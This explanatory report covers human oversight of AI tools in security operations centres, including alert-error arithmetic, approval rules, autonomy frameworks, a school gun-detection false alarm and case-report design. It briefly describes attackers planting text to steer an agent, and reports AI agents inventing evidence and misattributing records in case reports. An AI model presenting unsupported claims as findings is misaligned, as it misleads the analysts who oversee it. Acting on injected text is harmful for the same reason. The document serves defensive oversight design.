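# Human oversight and reporting for AI-driven security tools

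## AI tools in security operations and the people who supervise them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to any it finds. Detection systems send the team alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and few teams have the staff to investigate them all. Security teams therefore use AI to sort alerts, gather evidence and write up cases. Some also let it disconnect a suspect computer from the network without prior human approval. Human oversight of these tools means that people decide what a tool may do, check what it did and correct its mistakes.

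### One alert, from detection to closure

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations centre into detection, analysis and response. In detection, sensors compare activity with known attack patterns, or with a model of normal behaviour, and raise alerts. Analysis begins with triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or is a real attack. Junior analysts ("tier 1") do most of the triage and pass harder cases to tier 2, while tier 3 handles major incidents and looks for attackers that no alert has revealed. Response starts with containment, which limits an attack by, for example, isolating a computer or disabling an account. The team then removes the attacker and restores the systems.

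*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the work a typical ticket required in a large university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts as part of a 14-month field study. If an alert concerns traffic to a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks the address up in several public reputation services, then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of logs) for the internal machine that contacted it around that time. The log gives only a network address, which the university assigns to devices temporarily, so the analyst checks the lease records to see which device held it and a device registry to see who owns the device. The analyst then reaches a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious, writes a report, and closes the ticket or escalates it. Each lookup depends on the last, so a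 wrong timestamp near the start can lead the analyst to the wrong person's laptop. Analysts spend most of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

AI is used at several points in this sequence. Classifiers, which are models that learn from past alerts, score each new alert before an analyst sees it and either move it up the queue or suppress it. Language-model assistants answer analysts' questions in a chat window, such as what an unfamiliar command does. Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps, such as log queries, towards a goal. Banstola and colleagues' agent takes a ticket number, runs the same lookups as a human analyst and drafts the report. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the university's systems. Other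 agents can also close tickets or contain threats.

Research on AI tools in security operations relies heavily on laboratory data. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset tested a system in a working security operations center.

### Counting the errors

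Suppose a detection system raises 10,000 alerts, 50 of them from real attacks, and a tool then classifies every alert. The tool catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Tool flags it | Tool calls it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless activity | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

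The 498 are false positives, harmless activity judged malicious. The 5 are false negatives, or missed attacks, which are real attacks judged harmless. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, here 45 of 543, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, here 0.5%.

So a tool with respectable-sounding figures is wrong eleven times out of twelve when it raises a flag. The reason is the base rate. There are 199 harmless alerts for every attack, and a small percentage of a very large group outnumbers a large percentage of a tiny one. In general:

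precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For half its flags to be real attacks at the same recall, the tool would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%. The 0.5% base rate may also be too high. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to true attacks. At that rate, the same tool's precision falls to roughly 0.2%, or one real attack in about 550 flags.

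Two common performance measures, overall accuracy and the "false positive rate", can hide this. The tool in the example is right about 95% of the time, but a tool that called every alert harmless would be right 99.5% of the time while missing every attack. Agreement with human analysts has the same defect as overall accuracy. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for SOCs. Of the respondents who already use AI, 30% put its agreement with an experienced analyst at 90% or more. When nearly all alerts are harmless, that figure alone is weak evidence of how many attacks the AI misses. The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that get flagged (5% here), but a salesperson or analyst may mean the share of flags that are false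 (92% here).

A fair comparison also needs a realistic human baseline, because analysts don't investigate every alert. Kohgadai's respondents leave about 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material. In a Ponemon Institute survey for the vendor Crogl, reported by CIO Dive, enterprises received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated only 37% of them. Both companies sell products to deal with uninvestigated alerts, and their figures differ widely, so neither figure is a firm estimate. Still, analysts miss any attack whose alert they never open, so even a mediocre tool may be an improvement.

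### Approval, supervision and audit

People can check a tool before, during or after it acts. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the tool acts. For example, an agent proposes to isolate a laptop and waits for an analyst to confirm. Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In an audit, people check the tool's decisions after they have taken effect.

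Which alerts reach a person determines what each of these can catch. If a team requires approval for every flagged alert, an analyst will see all 45 detected attacks and 498 false alarms, but not the 5 attacks the tool missed. Those 5 are among the 9,457 alerts the tool labeled harmless, or about one in 1,900. A team has a chance of finding them only if it also reviews alerts labeled harmless, either before closing them or in an audit.

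Kohgadai's respondents estimated that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, so the 543 flagged alerts would take roughly 680 hours. An analyst who approves them faster than that is relying on evidence the tool gathered, which can be sensible if that evidence is open to checking. Live supervision allows even less time. If the 10,000 alerts are one day's load, one person watching around the clock has under nine seconds for each.

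Closing an alert should count as an action for these purposes, although it changes no system. If a tool wrongly closes an alert, the attacker carries on and nobody complains, whereas the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop soon would.

### Why a person in the loop may not catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated tool's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite available evidence that this is wrong. Psychologists call the resulting errors commission and omission, respectively.

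In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, an AI agent reports that an outside address belongs to a routine update service, and the analyst closes the ticket even though the log excerpt in the same report shows gigabytes leaving the network at night. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the tool did not flag it. An employee calls to say that password prompts keep appearing on her phone, but the analyst takes no action because the dashboard shows no alerts. Evidence from outside the tool, such as her call, is common. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that in 77% of cases respondents named users' own reports among the triggers for a SOC response.

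Complacency is a related failure of attention in which a person monitors the tool less closely than its error rate warrants, typically after it has performed well for a long time. The base rate makes this easy to do: in the example above, an analyst who agrees with the tool's benign verdicts will be right about 1,900 times for each time they are wrong. Experiments have measured how much people over-rely on such advice. Analysts who stop investigating for themselves may also lose the skill they need to check the tool.

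Practitioners already worry about relying too much on AI tools. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more, their concern moved from false positives, a long-standing problem in the job, to attacks missed through over-reliance. The interviewers had asked participants to assess a list of five risks that included over-reliance, which may account for some of the worry. The interviews also don't measure how often over-reliance leads to missed attacks.

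### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' systems for attacks. The researchers classified each query by task, by hand. In the largest group, 31%, analysts asked about commands, usually by pasting a line of code and asking what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict on whether something was malicious.

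Singh and colleagues interpret that 4% as a sign that analysts want evidence and context but prefer to make the decision themselves. This is plausible, but analysts may also have seen little point in asking for a verdict because the model lacked the details of the case. It had no connection to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential information. The low number of requests also doesn't mean that the model had little influence. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and inferred the intent behind it, so an analyst who asked only for an explanation could still receive something close to a verdict.

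Use was also uneven. One analyst sent around 600 of the queries, 34 of the 45 analysts fell into the low-use group, and 13 used the tool for only a month or two. Total use still rose from fewer than ten queries a day to more than thirty.

The larger gap is that the researchers had no data on the speed of triage, false positives, the accuracy of the model's answers or whether investigations reached the right conclusion. The study therefore shows that some analysts found GPT-4 worth returning to, but not whether it made them better at their jobs. *AI cybersecurity study*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, announces a follow-up with two years of data and a qualitative analysis of analysts' experiences.

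Banstola and colleagues' more recent study of the university agent had different results. Experienced analysts could use the agent on live tickets for the last four months of the fieldwork. Unlike eSentire's chat window, it gave them a complete draft, with the evidence laid out as they would have done it themselves, and they reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. The study estimates that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of the time per ticket, though this relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. One would expect high reuse both when attentive users have a good tool and when users over-rely on it, so the reuse rate is not enough to determine which happened here.

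### How much autonomy teams gave AI in 2026

Of the 444 security staff in Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% of respondents have made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% use them outside one, where rules about approval or audit are hard to apply.

The most often quoted figure for full autonomy, 14%, comes from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells AI security products. In the fuller results, published in Darktrace's *Chapter 3* (2026), 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions". Another 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only makes recommendations. The vendor Secure.com, in its blog post *Is an AI SOC Safe to Trust?*, misreports the 14% as the share of security professionals who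 let AI close alerts with no human involved, and attributes it to a Cloud Security Alliance survey. The question was not about closing alerts, and the alliance, an industry association, only hosted a reprint of Darktrace's report.

Kohgadai's survey comes closest to covering alert closure, though its numbers also come from a vendor and call for the same caution. Forty percent of its respondents run AI in their SOC. Of those, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closure. The other 43%, about 17% of the whole sample, do not, but they may skip some reviews and still have a person close each ticket. The 17% is therefore better read as an upper limit on unattended closure than as an estimate. Thirty percent of the AI users let the tool take low-risk actions automatically, and a further 13% also allow medium-risk actions. None grants the tool full unsupervised autonomy.

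Other vendors' figures vary with the question. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that the company Kai found 32% of organisations allow automated remediation without human approval. Kai's questions dealt largely with finding and fixing vulnerabilities, where "remediation" can mean installing a patch, so its figure does not contradict Darktrace's 14%. Support for automation is much more common than its current use. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, and 22% were ready to automate it fully.

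In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said that AI in their SOC can act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their own deployments are, but some analysts may also not know what the tool has permission to do. A new supervisor of such a tool would do better to read its permission settings than to rely on either group's account.

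## Deciding what the tool may do without approval

A team should set approval rules for each action, not for the whole tool. One agent may be able to search logs, close alerts, isolate laptops and disable accounts, and a rule strict enough for disabling accounts would halt the log searches. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology consultancy Dariel, told IT-Online that he decides how much to automate based on an action's consequences. If an action has limited impact and is easy to undo, the agent can take it with little or no approval. The agent should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, reach more systems or change who has access to what, and some actions should be off-limits. This is one practitioner's opinion, but a team can easily turn it into a procedure.

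### Listing and rating the actions

An organization can start by listing everything the tool's permission settings allow, including actions nobody plans to use. It can then rate each action by the harm it does if the tool is wrong, how easily someone can reverse it, how many people or machines it reaches, and what an attacker could do while the tool waits for approval. With these ratings, it can assign each action to prior approval, live supervision, audit or prohibition. The ratings below are for an imaginary retailer.

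| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Reach | Cost of delay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Almost none | Nothing to reverse | None | Slower investigation | Audit |
| Close an alert as benign | An attack continues | Only if someone reopens it | One case | Analyst's time | Audit |
| Isolate one laptop | One person loses some work | Yes, in minutes | One machine | High | Live supervision |
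| Isolate the payment server | Sales stop | Yes, but lost sales stay lost | All customers | High | Prior approval |
| Change administrators' access | Staff lose control of systems | Partly | Whole network | Medium | Prior approval |
| Wipe a disk | Permanent loss of data and evidence | No | One machine | Low once isolated | Prohibited |

Live supervision works for isolating the laptop because a person who spots a mistake can undo it before it does much harm. It wouldn't help with wiping the disk, which can't be undone. Wiping is also rarely urgent, since isolation has already cut the attacker off, so the retailer loses little by leaving it to a person.

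Security staff need leadership's help to fill in the table. Slankamenac wants leadership to name the processes the organisation must not interrupt and those where an agent may act immediately. Where agents may act immediately, he suggests accepting that perhaps one or two percent of actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand.

### When acting at once is worth the risk

For actions such as isolating a machine, waiting for approval and acting at once can both do harm. Let p be the probability that the case is a real attack, D the damage a real attack would do during the wait, and W the harm done by acting on a false alarm. D excludes damage after the wait because a person who approves the action then still prevents it.

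If the tool acts at once, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × W. If it waits, the expected cost is p × D. Acting at once is cheaper when

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or, rearranged, p > W ÷ (W + D).

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and that isolating it immediately during a real attack prevents $20,000 of damage. The threshold is then 500 ÷ 20,500, or about 2.4%. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $200,000 in lost sales, and isolating it immediately during a real attack prevents $100,000 of damage, the threshold is 200,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 67%.

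The laptop threshold of 2.4% is surprisingly low. At that level, about 40 of every 41 isolated laptops would have nothing wrong with them, which is very far from Slankamenac's one or two percent. The arithmetic is right given its inputs, but $500 probably understates the cost once the tool starts isolating laptops for no reason every month and employees demand that someone switch it off.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. Take the tool from the earlier example, which flagged 45 real attacks and 498 harmless alerts, and assume that every alert concerns a different laptop. About 8% of its flags are real, which is above the threshold. Isolating every flagged laptop prevents $900,000 of damage and costs about $249,000. If only 0.01% of alerts are attacks, about 0.2% of flags are real, and the same policy prevents about $18,000 of damage at a cost of $250,000. The tool's recall and false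 positive rate are the same in both cases, but in the second it should need approval before isolating a laptop.

The derivation also assumes that the approver catches every wrong action. If the approver catches only a fraction c, waiting avoids only c × W, and the threshold falls to cW ÷ (cW + D). For the payment server, an approver who catches half the mistakes lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%. If the approver clicks "yes" to everything, c and the threshold are both zero, because approval only adds delay. A team in that position should repair the approval step or find a less harmful action rather than give the tool more freedom, because it has lost a safeguard it was counting on.

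The tool can often take a less harmful action than full isolation. Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at the security vendor Sophos, described two to PCQuest: stopping a suspicious process from moving across systems, and preventing a user from opening additional sessions while analysts investigate. Suppose that blocking new sessions on the payment server costs $5,000 if the alert is false and prevents $60,000 of damage if it is real. The threshold drops to about 8%, and the tool can block new sessions at once while a person considers full isolation.

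Closing an alert needs a different comparison, because the saving comes from skipping a person's review. Let R be the cost of that review and L the loss from a missed attack. Closing without review is cheaper when the expected loss, p × L, is less than R. At $60 an hour, the 75 minutes that Kohgadai's respondents gave for a thorough investigation cost $75. In the earlier example, 5 of the 9,457 alerts labelled harmless were attacks, so with L at $20,000 the expected loss is about $11 per alert, well below the cost of review. Review becomes cheaper when a missed attack costs more than about $142,000, which is not unusual for a serious breach. A team might therefore let the tool close alerts about ordinary laptops but have a person review those about its most valuable systems.

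Bugal said that autonomous functions already review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed detection service, with further analysis when an earlier stage isn't confident enough. He didn't say how many of those closures were wrong.

### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a reliable estimate of p, but a poorly calibrated tool may report 90% confidence and be right far less often. The share of similar past flags that proved to be real attacks is a better starting point. A rough estimate is enough for the laptop, since 10% and 60% both lead to isolation, but the payment server requires a more accurate one because 60% and 75% fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

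Attackers can also influence p. An agent reads emails, logs, tickets and web pages, and Slankamenac warns that anyone whose text it reads can try to push it towards a particular action. If an attacker's text leads the tool to conclude that the payment server is compromised, the tool will take the server offline. That is a reason to keep prior approval for such a server even when the stated p is above 67%.

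The expected-cost rule also fails for irreversible actions. It relies on losses evening out over many decisions, but a company that deletes its only copy of a customer database may not stay in business long enough for that to happen. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting when an action, such as wiping a disk, can still be taken tomorrow but can't be undone.

The last failure comes from repeating one mistake across many machines. Suppose a routine software update resembles malware, so the tool puts p at 5% on each of 2,000 laptops and isolates them all. Every isolation passes the 2.4% test, but they all depend on the same judgement about the update, so if one is wrong, they all are. With the whole workforce offline and a queue at the helpdesk, the cost per laptop might be $10,000 instead of $500, which would raise the threshold to 33%. A real attack spreading through 2,000 laptops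 would also do more damage per machine, so D may need to rise too. A simple defence is to limit how many machines the tool can isolate in an hour. Once the tool reaches that limit, a person must look at what the cases have in common before any more machines go offline.

### Published autonomy levels and agent roles

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose a more general scheme in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. It has five levels of autonomy, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, and each level has a score, A.

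| Level | A | What the tool does | Closest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing; analysts work by hand | None needed |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and suggests steps | Analyst makes every decision |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares responses and waits for confirmation of critical ones | Prior approval |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails and isolates computers, and refers unusual cases to analysts | Live supervision |
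| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Finds attacks, contains them and starts recovery | Audit |

The score comes from an equation:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the tool, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the tool's explainability, past performance and certainty.

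The equation sensibly gives less autonomy for risky, complex work and more to tools with a good record, but it has serious problems as a way of setting permissions. For the payment server, with complexity at 0.4, risk at 0.9, equal weights of 0.5 and trust at 0.8, A is 0.87. That falls in the gap between Levels 3 and 4 and would let the tool isolate the server without asking. Yet Mohsin and colleagues use critical servers as their example of where a Level 2 tool should wait for confirmation. At full trust, A equals 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted tool could wipe disks unattended. The trust score can also be high for poor reasons. With equal weights, a tool with perfect scores for explainability and certainty gets 0.67 for trust even if its past performance scores zero. The equation also has no term for the harm caused by delay, which is often the main argument for letting a tool act.

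Mohsin and colleagues tried the framework in a simulated exercise in which attackers and defenders fought over a model of a seaport. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. Analysts checked everything it flagged at first, then let it handle routine classifications and some containment under supervision. The paper reports that investigation time fell from three hours to one and that false positives fell from 70% to 35%. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks. No comparison team worked without the assistant, and CyberAlly's training data came partly from earlier exercises in the same series, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary company. Mohsin and colleagues also did not fit the equation to data or test whether its scores lead to better decisions.

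*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, a proposal by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, divides agents into four roles. An Assistant recommends and summarises but never acts independently. An Auto-Pilot carries out predefined actions in high-volume, low-stakes work. A Companion reasons alongside the analyst on harder cases, and an Operator makes and executes decisions within set limits, for instance in urgent containment. One product could fill several of these roles, so each of its permissions still needs its own review.

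The more useful part of the proposal is organisational. Yaich and colleagues list 29 existing functions of a SOC and add a thirtieth, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight". Tier 1 analysts would review and approve proposed triage and containment, tier 2 would adjust the response strategy, and tier 3 would set the agents' structure and constraints. Making oversight a separate function lets a manager staff and schedule it. Nobody is likely to have time for it if the team treats it as a by-product of installing the tool. However, Yaich and colleagues don't estimate the hours required, and they leave prototypes and validation to future work, so the proposal remains untested.

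### How many approvals a person can give

Suppose one analyst receives 400 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks and no other work, the analyst has 72 seconds for each. Even if the tool has gathered good evidence, that is barely enough time to read a summary and open one log.

The team should base the number of actions that need approval on the time analysts have to review them. If an analyst has four hours per shift for approvals and a proper check takes ten minutes, the analyst can review 24 of 400 requests. Those should be the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. The other 376 can be handled with a less harmful automatic step, a limit on the number of actions, or an audit. The team also has to decide whether the tool should act when nobody answers a request, such as one to isolate a server at 3 a.m. It's safer to choose this default in advance than to discover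 it during an attack.

Analysts may not want the approver's job. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about whether people or automation should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little desire for anything in between. Yet an in-between arrangement seems to be the most common, since 70% of respondents in Darktrace's survey said that AI in their SOC can act with human approval.

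Analysts' preferences aren't evidence of their performance, since analysts who dislike approvals might still use them to catch serious mistakes. But a reluctant approver with 72 seconds is unlikely to catch many. The survey therefore supports giving the tool whole tasks when the stakes are low enough and keeping approvals for the few decisions where a person has both the time and the information to say no.

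### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

An approval step also fails if people can get around it. On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns, had flagged the student, who had been eating Doritos. According to The Baltimore Banner, the vendor's monitoring team had reviewed the image, thought it showed something that closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district's safety staff.

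The district's staff then correctly cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and the cancellation at 7:05–7:06. Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert leads to no further action, and principals receive alerts only for awareness. But at 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

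Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police. Fifteen people had received the alert. The district said it had trained administrators in person, but investigators couldn't verify this because there were no attendance logs.

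The students have since sued the district, the police department and Omnilert. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, whereas school officials had said she didn't know about it. The complaint also gives the alert's confidence rating as 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the allegations. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to law enforcement. The two figures are a good reason to check such ratings against outcomes before relying on them, though they don't prove that the rating was meaningless, since many of those alerts may have had lower ratings.

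CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that the superintendent had described the system as one in which a person must verify a threat before police respond. People checked the alert within two minutes, but their decision blocked only the official route to the police. The original alert stayed on the phones of people who could contact the police another way. The same thing can happen in a SOC if an analyst rejects the tool's proposal to disable an account, but the alert has also gone to the IT helpdesk, where somebody disables the account by hand.

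One remedy is to send unreviewed alerts to fewer people. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that this can prevent miscommunication. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. In a SOC, the helpdesk should also have to look up the analyst's decision before making changes to the account.

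The tool needs enforced limits as well as written instructions. Slankamenac points out that an agent instructed "don't disable a privileged account without approval" will probably comply. If the limit matters, the workflow should block the action until it is approved. Likewise, if an agent must never delete infrastructure, its account shouldn't have permission to delete anything.

### Introducing the tool in stages

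Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually, mainly so that analysts accept it. This also lets a team measure p on its own alerts before anything depends on it.

At the first stage, the tool has read-only access, like the university agent that Banstola and colleagues studied. Next, the tool records which containment actions it would have taken and when, while analysts handle the cases as usual. If it would have isolated 200 laptops and analysts find that 30 were under attack, p for that action is about 15%, which is well above the 2.4% threshold but would be far too low for isolating a payment server.

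The team can then let the tool propose a few reversible actions for approval, and later take the safest of them without approval. A sensible first permission might be to isolate single laptops during office hours, with an hourly limit, a list of machines the tool may never touch, and someone on duty who can reverse its decisions. Slankamenac suggests checking before the tool goes live that the organisation can say which systems the agent can reach and where it has to stop and escalate.

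Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing completed investigations to check whether the tool classified alerts correctly and acted appropriately. That is long enough to learn a lot about false alarms but maybe not about missed attacks, because a small organisation might see only a handful of real attacks in six months. An uneventful trial is therefore better evidence for giving the tool more authority to isolate laptops than for giving it more authority to close alerts.

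The team should use recorded results to decide whether to move the tool forward or back a stage. A major vendor update should also be grounds for moving it back, because the team measured p on a model it no longer runs.

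## What the report on a single case should contain

People who approve, supervise or audit an AI tool usually work from its case reports, the accounts of individual cases that the tool gives the analyst. If a report leaves out a failed search or mixes the model's guesses with log entries, the analyst may read it carefully and still approve the wrong action. A good report lets the analyst trace each claim to a record and see what the tool did not examine.

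### One alert, reported badly and well

Suppose that FIN-23, a laptop belonging to a retailer, sends 3.1 GB to an unfamiliar outside address between 02:14 and 02:31 one night. The detection system raises an alert, and the AI tool produces this report:

> **Verdict: benign.** FIN-23 ran a routine cloud backup overnight. The destination has a clean reputation, and no suspicious programs were running on the laptop. No action is needed.

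Each sentence has some basis, but the evidence is weak. The network log labels the traffic "nightly-backup", but the program that sends the traffic chooses the label, so an attacker could have written it. Neither of two reputation services lists the address as malicious, but neither has any entry for it. A search of the laptop's process records (the programs it ran) returned nothing because the laptop stopped sending records at 01:50, before the transfer began. An analyst could discover these weaknesses only by repeating the investigation.

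A better report on the same case has the following parts.

| Part | Entry for FIN-23 | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Uncertain; an analyst should look at it now | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |
| Evidence, with source | 3.1 GB sent to one address (network log, record 1). FIN-23 held the sending address that night (lease log, record 2). No entry in two reputation services (records 3 and 4) | Invented facts, misread records, the wrong laptop |
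| Queries run | Six, each with its search terms, time range and number of results | A mistyped address, a wrong time zone |
| Data missing or not searched | No process records after 01:50 (record 5). Email and file server not searched | A failed search presented as a clean result |
| Explanations considered | Company backup: ruled out, because it runs at 23:00 to another address (record 6). Personal cloud storage: still possible | Settling on the first plausible story |
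| Uncertainty | The program that sent the data is unknown. The laptop's own disk or its owner could settle it | False confidence |
| Proposed action | Block the address for the whole company; needs approval | A response out of proportion to the evidence |
| Actions already taken | Isolated FIN-23 at 02:33; the duty analyst can reverse this | An action that nobody knows about, or that never happened |
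| Text from outside | The sender labelled the traffic "nightly-backup"; unverified | A verdict that rests on an attacker's words |

The tool ran the same six queries for both reports. The retailer lets it isolate single laptops without approval, so the report lists the isolation under actions already taken. The company-wide block still needs a person's approval. If the report said only "isolate FIN-23", the analyst would have to guess whether the tool had already done it.

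Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) drew up a checklist for SOC reports in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, using 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It includes many of the same points, such as the source of each piece of evidence and how the analyst obtained it. The practitioners wanted the report to make clear whether the alert was real, how urgent it was and why. They complained that writers often don't document how they examined alternatives such as a false positive. One said that reports often just list network addresses, so the reader has to investigate again to learn what those systems are for.

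People can still disagree about whether a report satisfies the checklist. A practitioner and one of the researchers separately applied it to ten real reports and agreed on only a little over 60% of the items.

The entry for missing or unsearched data is easy to leave out and probably matters most for missed attacks. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 language models disk copies from ten compromised cloud machines, along with the alerts those machines had produced. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed, but struggled to search the disks for intrusions that had triggered no alert. A report that lists only findings would look the same whether the model had searched the disk and found nothing or had never searched it. A model that skips a data source may also fail to report the omission, so ordinary software should write this entry by comparing the model's queries with a fixed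 inventory of sources.

### Separating the model's sentences from retrieved records

When an agent looks something up, a tool returns a record, such as a log entry or a reputation page, and the model writes about it, but the model can also write a sentence that is not based on any record. On one ticket in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the agent named a web domain as a suspicious indicator. The domain matched the pattern described in the alert, but it did not appear in the alert or in any lookup result. The model had invented it, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from. On two other tickets the agent called a lookup tool incorrectly, but those mistakes were easier to notice because the calls returned errors.

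Unsupported claims can be common in AI-written reports. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) compared 612 claims from six AI-written reports on Android evidence with evidence that people had reviewed. It found no support for 163 of the claims, or about 27%, although the models were prompted to keep to the evidence. Only four claims contradicted the evidence, so a reviewer who looks only for contradictions will miss nearly all the unsupported claims. The reviewer has to ask for the source of each claim.

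Restricting the model's source material seems to reduce unsupported claims. *DeepFaith* (2026) reports that 32% of claims in incident reports from an ordinary language model lacked support, compared with 8% from a system that ties the text to structured evidence. The system's designers ran this test themselves, and their evidence included other models' output, so a report could match the evidence and still repeat a mistaken detection. In *LODESTONE* (2026), the report generator writes one fact per step, cites published threat intelligence for it, and omits steps that lack support. If its search returns nothing, it records that it found no match. An omitted step may be the one that happened, so a case report should list the activity that the tool could not explain.

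The simplest arrangement is for the software around the model to insert the records itself, unedited, and for the model to cite a record number in every sentence it writes. Any sentence without a number appears under a heading such as "model's inference". Inferences are useful and often right, but the analyst should know when to check them.

A genuine record can also support the wrong conclusion. On another university ticket, the alert's reference section linked to a page about a malware sample as background reading. Nothing connected the sample to the computer under investigation, but the agent looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on that computer. A screenshot of the page would have been authentic but irrelevant. Labeling the claim "source: the alert's reference section" would have made the mistake much easier to see.

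### What analysts kept in the university SOC

Six analysts used the agent in the last four months of the 14-month study by Banstola and colleagues. Two researchers then examined 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of these tickets. The researchers compared the agent's draft on each ticket with the analyst's filed report and recorded what the analyst had kept, cut or reversed. They agreed on 99% of their coding decisions for the 78 tickets they used to test their consistency.

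Analysts reused all or part of the draft text in 98 tickets (91%). They kept the agent's verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the ticket with no action, usually leaving most of the investigation in place. Analysts tended to either keep a draft nearly whole or write their own. The text similarity between the filed report and the draft was at least 95% in 59 tickets and below 75% in 28. Even a report written from scratch had a similarity of about 50%, because both texts named the same machines and addresses.

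The study's counts imply the following changes of verdict.

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

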